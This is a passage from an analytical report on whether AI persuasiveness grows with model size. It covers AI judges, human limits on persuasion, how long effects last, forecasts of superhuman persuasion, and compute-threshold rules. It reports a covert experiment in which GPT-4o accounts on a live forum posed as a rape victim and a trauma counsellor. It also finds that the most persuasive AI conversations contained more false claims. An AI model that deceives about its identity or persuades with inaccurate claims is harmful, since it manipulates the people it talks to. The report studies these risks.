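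The way arguments are presented also affects weak and strong judges differently. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges' results were 6.3% better on average when two models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, but stronger judges' results were 2.8% to 3.7% worse. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave AI judges disputed legal cases and found that how persuadable a judge appeared depended on whether it heard one advocate or two. We can therefore infer little from debates about the human scaling studies, in which each participant heard only one side.

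### Can AI judges stand in for people?

AI judges do reasonably well at picking the more persuasive of two texts. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared verdicts from their scoring model, GPT-4o, with 211 human verdicts on which of two written justifications was more persuasive, and the two matched 77% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 40%, judging by the agreement statistic they report. But picking the more persuasive text doesn't show whether anyone's opinion changed. They summarize earlier validation work as finding that AI judges agree strongly with people when scoring arguments, but that results are mixed for changes in belief or behaviour. Anthropic's attempt to replace its human participants with models, described earlier, also went badly.

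One reason is that AI judges respond to things that contain no argument. Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning models persuaded far more often when the judge could see their reasoning, by 21 percentage points on average on the exam questions. To find out why, they replaced the reasoning with other text:

| What the judge saw besides the argument | Share of judges persuaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
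| The persuader's real reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text fragments of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding persuaded the judges nearly as well as reasoning did, and repetition persuaded them better. Content still mattered, since another model's reasoning, which might contradict the argument, made it less persuasive. If larger models write longer answers, judges like these would score them as more persuasive even if they argued no better. People seem less easily fooled by length, at least in the contest with champion debaters, where the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

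An AI judge may also change its answer without anyone persuading it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared the same stated answer with and without a speaker, and found that most of the apparent conformity remained without one. Small details of the prompt can matter just as much. When Laustsen and colleagues deleted Qwen 72B's own earlier answer from its prompt, Llama 70B's influence on it rose from 0.13 to 0.76, while the same deletion barely affected Llama as a judge. The increase for Qwen was much larger than any effect of persuader size.

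The way researchers build simulated people has a similarly large effect. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a DeepSeek model using a planned strategy persuaded 37% of a new set of simulated people designed with more psychological detail, but 89% to 100% of those in three older tests. A scaling study using the older tests would have had little room to show that a larger model persuades better.

AI judges can also be much easier to mislead than people. In Khan and colleagues' one-sided condition, AI judges chose the right answer 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while human judges chose it 78% of the time.

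An artificial target can also underestimate how well a model persuades people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing selected facts. The target was a simple program, not a language model, and it changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better by its preferences. When o3 had to find out those preferences by asking, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. When the targets were real people, o3 did better than the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see what the targets knew and wanted. Because the program responded only to relevant facts, it was not affected by whatever made o3 persuasive to people.

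AI judges are therefore useful for finding models that can't argue competently, or for narrowing down many prompts before testing a few on people. Before using them to estimate how persuasion grows with size, researchers would need to check them against a human slope, which they could do with the published static messages. An AI judge could answer the same four questions as the human participants, with and without reading each message, and researchers could fit the same line to the changes in its answers. Comparing slopes would be more informative than comparing individual messages, because each message had only about 27 human readers on average. If several different judges produced a slope near the human figure of 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, there would be some reason to use AI judges in place of people for models too new or too numerous to test any other way.

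## Does human psychology cap the gains from larger models?

A larger model still has to persuade the same people, who may change their minds only so far. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in *Science* that theories of human communication imply "hard psychological limits" to persuasion, which could stop the gains from size. A model may have no lasting effect on someone's opinion because the person is already near the end of the opinion scale, resists changing the belief, changes it but later drifts back, or never talks to the model. Of these, only resistance could plausibly flatten the scaling curve soon, and the data don't show that models have reached such a limit. The last two mostly make the gains from size matter less outside the laboratory.

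### The end of the opinion scale

Someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can move at most 10 points towards it, whoever is arguing. This limit affects comparisons between models. In an invented example, a small model closes 20% of the gap between each person's opinion and 100, and a larger model 25%.

| Starting opinion | Shift with small model | Shift with larger model | Gain from size |
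|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 50 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The gain from size is four times as large among opponents as among supporters. A study with many supporters would find a smaller gain than one with many opponents, even if both tested the same models.

Experiments with people show a similar pattern. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, frontier models beat human persuaders by 8.7 percentage points among participants at the 25th percentile of prior agreement with the position, but by only 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The researchers say this may be partly because participants who already agreed more had less room to move.

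The end of the scale doesn't yet limit the average effect much. If participants start near 50, they can move up to 50 points, and the largest effect that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in the UK conversation experiments, 15.9 pp, is less than a third of that.

### Why people might resist

Theories of persuasion disagree about why people resist, so they also make different predictions about what a better persuader would gain.

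In the 2026 expert study, 48% of people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the persuader group. These results fit badly with theories of motivated reasoning, which hold that people defend beliefs tied to their political group and that facts do little to move them. By that account, larger models should gain little with committed opponents.

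A rival theory is that new information moves people of all political views in the same direction, by similar and usually small amounts. Campaign research supports the claim that the amounts are small. In 59 experiments on political advertising, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (cited in the expert study) found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. If the theory is right, models that supply more facts should keep getting more persuasive, but by less and less as people run out of new things to learn. Consistent with this, the AI's lead over humans was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 percentage points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

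According to the elaboration likelihood model, by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people weigh arguments carefully when they are willing and able to think about them, and otherwise rely on shortcuts such as the number of arguments. A better persuader should win over careful listeners with stronger arguments, but it can persuade inattentive ones only through shortcuts, which may soon stop helping.

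In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of that trait. Subject expertise in physics, logic or probability did not protect people. After the researchers corrected for having tested ten traits, the link between enjoying effortful thinking and changes in people's confidence remained significant, but the link to successful persuasion narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). They suggest that people resisted by working through fluent, information-dense counterarguments. This takes effort, so such resistance might weaken as models produce more claims than a person can check.

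Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, two of the theorists behind the idea of hard limits, argue that people check whether a source is trustworthy and whether a claim fits what they already know, though they do accept good arguments. If they are right, distrust of the speaker would limit how persuasive both small and large models can be.

Before comparing seven frontier models, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested whether distrust of machines makes people harder to persuade, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. The chatbot told some people that it was human and others that it was an AI. It was equally persuasive in both cases, immediately and five weeks later. Distrust of machines therefore seems to offer little protection, although people in a paid survey may trust a researcher's chatbot more than voters would trust a campaign's.

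None of these theories gives a figure for how much people's views can change, so the only way to find a ceiling is to look for one in the data.

### The most persuasive combination tested

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive an AI would be if someone used every method in their UK experiments at once. They trained a statistical model to predict opinion change from the language model, its post-training, the prompt and whether the AI had personal information about the user. The prediction for each conversation came from data that excluded that conversation. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects and measured how much those 500 people's opinions had changed.

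The effect was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.5 pp in the preprint, compared with an average of 15.2 pp. (The accepted version gives 26.1 pp, but its reported percentage increase still matches 26.5.) These conversations contained about 22 fact-checkable claims each, four times the average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

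People don't seem to have been close to a limit on how far they can be persuaded. If they were, combining several methods should add less than the sum of their separate gains. The newer GPT-4o moved people 11.8 pp with an average prompt. In the same study, choosing the best of several replies added 0.8 pp to frontier models, personal information added 0.4 pp, and the prompt to use facts and evidence added 2.3 pp. These add up to 15.3 pp, close to the 15.9 pp measured with the methods combined, so the methods don't seem to have reduced each other's gains. The calculation is rough, because the gain from the prompt is measured against the basic prompt, not the average one, and an average over 500 conversations could easily be off by a point or more.

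One result looks like persuasion approaching a ceiling. Choosing among replies added 2.32 pp to the Llama models' baseline effect of 7.3 pp, but only 0.63 pp to the frontier models' baseline of 9.8 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues offer another explanation, that frontier models write more consistent replies, so choosing among them helps less. Prompting for facts and evidence showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, the two most persuasive models, gained more from it than the older GPT-4o did.

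There are also hints of flattening among the chat-tuned models. A flexible curve predicted their effects better than a straight line did, by 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual cut-off of two. The flattening is visible in the three Llama 3 models in the first study, where the effect rose from 5.2 pp at 8 billion parameters to 8.0 pp at 70 billion, but only to 8.7 pp at 405 billion. At 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute, the second step should have added about 1.4 pp instead of 0.75, though the shortfall is small enough to be chance.

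Even if this flattening is real, human psychology is unlikely to be the cause. A limit in people would apply to every persuader, and the newer GPT-4o got well past 9 pp with similar participants. The limit more likely came from the Llama models or the simple post-training they received. Any human limit is at least 15.9 pp and could be higher, since Hackenburg and colleagues chose only among replies to the same prompt and expect that choosing across prompts would work better.

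### Effects fade after the conversation

Most of a conversation's persuasive effect doesn't last. The table shows the main political studies that contacted participants again later. Chen and colleagues' results are converted from a five-point scale.

| Study | Persuader | Immediate effect | Later effect | Delay | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | GPT-4o, conversation | 8.8 pp | 3.2 pp | 1 month | 36% |
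| Hackenburg and colleagues | GPT-4o, static message | 6.1 pp | 3.0 pp | 1 month | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, conversation | 9.1 pp | 5.2 pp | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues | Human, video | 8.7 pp | 4.9 pp | 5 weeks | 56% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | Frontier models, conversation | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | Humans, conversation | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

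A second set of GPT-4o conversations, on a wider range of issues, kept 42% of their effect after a month.

Outside policy opinions, the evidence on whether effects last is mixed. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat with a bot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy, but most of the effect faded within a week. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that the effect on moral judgements had not faded after two weeks and was, if anything, larger. That study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result was barely significant (p = 0.043).

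No study in the table tests whether the time an effect lasts depends on model size, and the 2026 follow-up, at 5 to 10 months, covers only frontier models. If the same share of the effect lasts for every model, the gain from compute shrinks to that share. The 1.83 pp that chat-tuned models gain from a tenfold increase in compute would then be about 0.7 pp after a month and about 0.3 pp after 5 to 10 months.

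The extra persuasion from a better method may fade faster or slower than the total effect. In the UK, conversation with GPT-4o beat its static message by 2.7 pp at first but by only 0.2 pp a month later. If the advantage of larger models fades like that, size would hardly matter after a month. In the expert study, by contrast, the AI's lead over humans fell from 5.6 to 1.5 pp, a smaller proportional drop than in the AI's total effect. Both comparisons are noisy, and neither compares models of different sizes. To find out whether the advantage of larger models lasts, researchers would have to contact people again after conversations with chat-tuned models of several sizes.

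### Few people may choose to have the conversation

The experiments paid people to talk to a model. Chen and colleagues stress that outside a survey, a voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and almost all studies of AI persuasion measure only acceptance. Researchers still know little about how many people would talk politics with a campaign's chatbot without being paid. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics, but they may not be willing to spend 14 minutes, the median in the expert study, with a model that is trying to change their minds.

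*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK about campaign outreach on an issue that mattered to them. The outreach was described as coming from either a human or a chatbot, with the purpose of either informing or persuading. People found outreach by a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than outreach by a human. They also expected it to do less good, trusted the organisation behind it less, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. However, the chatbot did not consistently reduce their stated willingness to take part. Participants were responding to a description, and they could act more or less negatively when they receive a real message.

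Reaching people also costs money. Chen and colleagues used simulations to estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they found ordinary campaigning much easier to scale, and concluded in 2025 that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies.

Model size makes only a modest difference to these costs. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of current frontier models at 10.6 pp, so the 1.59 pp from a tenfold increase in compute would make each conversation 15% more effective. If the cost of reaching people stayed the same, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from, say, $60 to $52. A campaign could make the same saving by getting 23 people in 1,000 to talk instead of 20. According to the expert study, exposure to digital content in general also varies far more than the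 persuasiveness of each exposure.

Sceptics can also argue that if chatbots really moved opinion by 10 points, the effect should already be visible in polls or elections. Limited attention and settled opinions have always made it hard to change minds on a large scale, and the expert study acknowledges that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

Low use and weak detection could explain the lack of visible effects as well as human resistance to persuasion could. Suppose a campaign got 2% of voters to talk to a chatbot, the chatbot moved each of them by 10 pp, and 40% of that effect lasted until polling day. Average opinion among all voters would shift by 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.08 pp, which an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about 3 points, could not detect. Even if a fifth of all voters took part, the shift would be only 0.8 pp, and a rival campaign's chatbot might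 cancel it. Real elections also have no control group. The lack of visible effects is therefore weak evidence that people are hard to persuade in conversation, but it does suggest that AI persuasion has not yet been a large force in politics.

### Which limits would bend the curve?

Persuasive effects fade and some people refuse to talk to a model, so larger models gain less in practice, but the shape of the scaling curve does not necessarily change. If every model loses the same share of its effect and the same share of people refuse to talk to it, a log-linear curve stays log-linear but becomes shallower. In the example of a campaign that reaches 2% of voters, a tenfold increase in compute would add about 0.015 pp to average opinion a month later.

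These two limits would flatten the curve only if they affected larger models more. Larger models might, for example, put people off with long replies full of facts. Paid participants showed no sign of this. In the expert study, people averaged 6.5 turns with AI that had no limit on its replies and 6.4 with AI held to short, slow replies. Volunteers with other things to do might react differently.

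People who already agree have less room to move on the opinion scale, which makes the curve shallower for them, but this would flatten the average only at effects several times larger than today's. Resistance to persuasion could flatten it sooner. If it does, larger models, better post-training and better prompts should all stall at about the same level of persuasion, because they would all face the same resistance. In the UK experiments, though, the largest chat-tuned models had effects near 9 percentage points, while the best combination of methods reached 15.9.

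## What do the trends imply for forecasts of superhuman persuasion?

At the current growth in training compute, model size alone should add about 1 percentage point a year to the persuasive effect of a conversation. AI has already out-persuaded champion debaters in text chats, but that is because human experts are only a few points better than ordinary people, and because speed, prompting and post-training added more than size did. Neither the yearly gain from size nor the wins over experts give much support to forecasts of AI that can persuade almost anyone of anything.

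### The forecasts

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this could lead to "some very strange outcomes". *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes this post next to one from 19 October 2026 by Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who expects "super persuasive super intelligences" to win over many people at once, perhaps including himself. Neither man gave a date or a definition. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on 17 October 2025 (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler), Altman said he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

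Other forecasters gave probabilities, but for the narrower question of whether OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating from "medium" to "high" during 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and the median answer was 40%, according to Epoch AI's review of the results. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question could not be settled. The respondents expected fast progress in general, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

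*Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st...* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asked nearly the same thing in February 2025. Ten forecasters put the chance at 41%, and an earlier snapshot with eight forecasters stood at 40%. These forecasts are about what one company would announce, so they are only indirect evidence of how persuasive people expected AI to become.

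Altman's prediction that superhuman persuasion will come before general AI can be compared with forecasts of general AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's estimates of when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. If AI already persuades better than human experts at persuasion, Altman's order holds by more than twenty years on those dates. But AI will probably reach that level in any single skill before it does so in all of them, so his claim is close to trivial unless "superhuman" means something demanding.

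### Four meanings of "superhuman"

In its weakest sense, superhuman persuasion means that AI persuades better than ordinary people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model as a "medium" risk if it was as persuasive as a conversation with a randomly chosen person. In a stronger sense, the term means that AI beats people who persuade professionally or competitively.

A third meaning is that AI beats every human, including the best. Linch's (2026) article for the research organisation Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, gives Bill Clinton's face-to-face political conversations as an example of "peak human" persuasion. Linch calls AI genuinely superhuman only if it is meaningfully better than such people in several important respects.

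The fourth meaning is the ability to persuade people whom no argument would otherwise persuade, rather than to outperform other persuaders. OpenAI reserved its top risk level, "critical", for content that could "convince almost anyone" to act against their natural interest, and described this as a superhuman threat. The level below, "high", required a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" who could dramatically affect elections.

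A model can easily meet the second definition without coming near the fourth. If a champion debater shifts average opinion by 8 percentage points and a model shifts it by 13, the model is the better persuader, but many listeners may still disagree with both.

### AI against lay people, debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on the first three meanings comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026), which tested AI systems against champion debaters. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited online, in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026.

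In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100. A website then matched them live with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. They exchanged 2 to 10 turns of text with the persuader and rated the position again. Every AI model got the prompt that had worked best in the UK conversation experiments, with instructions to use facts and evidence. The website blocked copying and pasting, so human persuaders had to type everything.

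The team made the human persuaders as strong as they could. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 lay people and invited the top tenth. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions, paid them for about eight hours of research each, and let them vote on which policy positions everyone would argue. They also paid professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm £140 an hour. The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The best persuader in each group, except the random lay people, won £1,000.

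| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The last row compares the debaters with AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use AI's average over three experiments. The uncoached debaters were 6.0 pp behind AI in their own experiment.

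Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its prompt, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement may be due to chance.

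Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the team held the AI to about the same length and delay, the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Participants rated the limited AI about 12 points lower than the unlimited AI on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned, but only 7 points lower on how well it understood them. This suggests that the AI's lead came mainly from the amount of information it could deliver.

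No individual human did better than the AI either. The team estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 pp, against 13.9 pp for the AI. Their method pulls noisy individual estimates towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were nominally above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

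The fourth experiment measured money instead of opinions. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so the AI brought in more than three times as much extra money. (The paper's abstract says "nearly 3x", and Clark, in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter, quotes an earlier version in which the AI's lead was 10.8 pence instead of 14.7.)

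Most of that lead came from larger donations rather than extra donors. The AI persuaded only 6 more people in 100 to give anything than the canvassers did, while its donors gave 12.9 pence more each. That is a large advantage for a fundraiser, but far short of being able to get almost anyone to act against their interest. About four and a half months later, the team offered participants another £1 bonus and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. Linch also points out that results for fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations.

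AI has therefore passed the first two tests in typed conversations between strangers. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people speak at roughly 150, so the AI would lose much of its speed advantage in person or by phone. Hackenburg and colleagues add that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested, and that people might respond more to someone they know. Linch, who uses a much broader definition of persuasion and gives more weight to real-world impressions than to experiments, puts current AI between the median human and the median professional.

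### Were the newer models better?

The experiments used three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) and three from 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20). Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the two Claude models were the strongest persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best, which is why they chose it for the donation experiment. So a Claude model from 2025 beat OpenAI and xAI models from 2026. This fits Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the company that made a model mattered more than its release date.

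The experiments' dates allow a rough check on progress. The first two took place around November 2025, before the three newest models came out, and the third around April 2026. The team found no meaningful difference in results between the three experiments, so the newer models can't have brought a large gain. This is consistent with the scaling results, because five months of growth in compute should add only about 0.5 pp. The models' sizes are undisclosed, so we can't estimate a scaling slope from these experiments.

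### What more compute would add

Hackenburg and colleagues extended the fitted line from the UK conversation experiments beyond the largest models of May 2025. On that line, a model with 10 times the compute would be 1.59 pp more persuasive, and one with 100 times the compute would be 3.19 pp more.

Turning this into a forecast requires a rate of growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The yearly gain is then

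gain per year = slope × log₁₀(yearly growth) = 1.59 × 0.7 ≈ 1.1 pp

If compute grows fivefold a year, the trend implies a gain in persuasiveness of about 1.1 pp a year, slightly below the 1.3 pp implied by the faster growth that Kearns reports. At the fivefold rate, compute increases tenfold in about 1.4 years and a hundredfold in about 2.9 years. Using Epoch AI's range of four to six times a year changes the estimate only to between 1.0 and 1.2 pp. The uncertainty in the slope matters more, because its interval of 1.07 to 2.13 pp per tenfold increase in compute corresponds to between 0.7 and 1.5 pp a year.

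The choice of models and of growth rate can change the forecast further:

| Assumption | Slope per tenfold | Growth in compute per year | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, current growth | 1.59 pp | 5× | 1.1 pp |
| Chat-tuned models only | 1.83 pp | 5× | 1.3 pp |
| Developer post-trained models only | 0.32 pp | 5× | 0.2 pp |
| All models, training runs stop getting longer | 1.59 pp | 3.6× | 0.9 pp |
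| All models, compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 1.59 pp | 2.5× | 0.6 pp |

At these rates, AI would not soon become "superhuman" in the stronger senses. Its 4.6 pp lead over elite debaters would take about four years to double at 1.1 pp a year. Raising the average shift from 13 pp to 40 pp, where one might begin to say that AI can move almost anyone, would take 17 tenfold increases in compute, or about 24 years at the current rate. The trend line can't support a forecast that far out, because it is based on models that span fewer than five orders of magnitude in compute.

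### Why AI passed the experts despite weak scaling

The range of human ability in these conversations is narrow enough that even slow progress would cross it quickly. Random lay people moved opinion by 4.7 pp and elite debaters by 8.3 pp, a difference of 3.6 pp. Within each group, the standard deviation between individuals was only about 0.7 pp. On the slope above, a model that matched an ordinary person would match an elite debater after 2.3 tenfold increases in compute, or a little over three years of growth.

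Model size was not the main reason AI crossed that threshold. The table shows other influences on persuasion and how long compute would have to grow to produce the same gain.

| Change | Gain | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 1.59 pp | 1.4 years |
| Prompt for facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 pp | 2.1 years |
| Conversation instead of a static message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 pp | 2.6 years |
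| Newer post-training (GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025) | 3.50 pp | 3.1 years |
| No limit on length and speed, instead of human limits | 4.2 pp | 3.8 years |

These gains should not be added together, because they overlap. Several of them come from getting more information into the conversation. But each is larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and the last is almost as large as the AI's lead over the debaters. A forecaster who looked only at the scaling curve would have missed most of what put AI ahead.

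Expertise also helps people persuade by letting them make more fact-checkable claims, but AI can make such claims faster because a person has to recall and type each one. Humans and AI both tended to be more persuasive when they made more of these claims. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims, as the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to how strongly they felt their partner had lied. A model that produces claims quickly can therefore gain an advantage even when some of them are wrong.

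### How the extrapolation could fail

The forecast of about 1 percentage point a year for the effect of a single paid conversation seems more likely to be too low than too high. It assumes that only compute changes, but developers will also change other things, including post-training, which has already produced larger gains than increases in model size.

Better training methods are the most direct way for models to exceed a forecast based on these trends. If gains like GPT-4o's 3.50 pp in under eight months continued, persuasiveness would rise by more than 5 pp a year, although a single pair of models is weak evidence for a trend. The persuasion training in the UK experiments was also fairly simple. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to choose among candidate replies, but they did not use its predictions to retrain the model that wrote the replies. A better-funded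 developer could do that. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most transcripts from the expert study partly because, combined with the persuasion results, they could help someone train a persuasive model.

Long relationships could matter even more. The experiments measure one conversation with a stranger, but many people talk to the same chatbot every day. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has one persuasive conversation a month, that each adds E points, and that a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next. After many months, the effect just after a conversation approaches

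E / (1 − r)

With E = 10 pp and r = 0.4, about the share that remained a month after the UK conversations with GPT-4o, the formula gives 16.7 pp. The extra 6.7 pp is more than four tenfold increases in compute would add. The formula assumes that each conversation is as effective as the first, which is doubtful, since the model may run out of new arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as an open question. They also note that messages from friends can be unusually effective. If people came to trust a chatbot as they trust a friend, it might gain the same advantage, and Altman's worry about accidental persuasion would then apply.

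AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could use tactics that no chat experiment allows, such as choosing whom to approach and when, following up for weeks, or running many accounts that appear to agree with one another. Linch describes a hint of this in a covert experiment by Zurich researchers, who let GPT-4o argue on the live r/ChangeMyView forum. Its accounts reached the 98th percentile of users, compared with the 78th in OpenAI's own test. Some accounts lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Forum members judged the live replies and hired graders judged OpenAI's, so the gap between the percentiles doesn't show how much the deception added. Linch still takes the result as a sign that laboratory tests, which have to be ethical, understate what an unscrupulous operator could do.

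The forecast could also be too high, because growth in compute may slow. Part of that growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and that by around 2027 it will reach about nine months, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. Without the contribution from longer runs, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Leading developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expects that once this share is large, growth in their compute will depend more directly on total chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, the lowest growth rate in the earlier table.

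Developers may also stop spending their extra compute on pre-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and the measured trend would then not apply to the growth in total compute. The trend may flatten too. If the slope for developer post-trained models is the true effect of size at the frontier, growth in compute would add almost nothing to persuasiveness.

Humans may also be closer to the limit of persuasion than to the limits of other skills. People have had to persuade each other for as long as they have had language, whereas very few have needed to prove theorems. If evolution and culture have already found most of what works in conversation, AI could stay faster and produce more words without discovering much that a good human persuader doesn't know. The tie between the coached debaters and the AI held to human speed and length fits this view, but it would also fit a model that was still improving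 and happened to match them in 2025. Repeating the limited condition with each new generation of models would help distinguish these explanations. If the limited AI began to beat coached debaters by a growing margin, its arguments would be improving, since its speed and length are held fixed.

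## What does weak scaling mean for compute thresholds and misuse?

Lawmakers in the EU and California use training compute to decide which AI developers must manage serious risks. A tenfold increase in compute adds only about 1.6 percentage points to the persuasive effect of a conversation, and better post-training can add more, so these rules don't reliably identify the most persuasive models. Weak scaling also lets small groups come close to the persuasiveness of frontier models. Controlling the largest models is therefore less of an advantage than many people feared, unless developers keep better post-training methods to themselves.

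### How the thresholds work

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy imposes duties on a model's developer. Developers plan compute before training, so they can tell early whether the rules will apply, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model "with systemic risk" (European Commission, *Article 51*, as amended to 27 July 2026). Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation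 of synthetic training data.

California's SB 53 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), this total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

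Federal policy in late 2026 has no compute threshold. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a 2023 order that had imposed testing and reporting duties on developers, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on a classified test of hacking ability, which the head of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

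The details of this arrangement are not public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the framework in early August without publishing it, and calls it voluntary in name only. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models the framework covers among the unknowns. California's threshold may not last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years.

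### Which rules cover manipulation?

| Rules | What brings a model under them | Manipulation named as a risk? |
|---|---|---|
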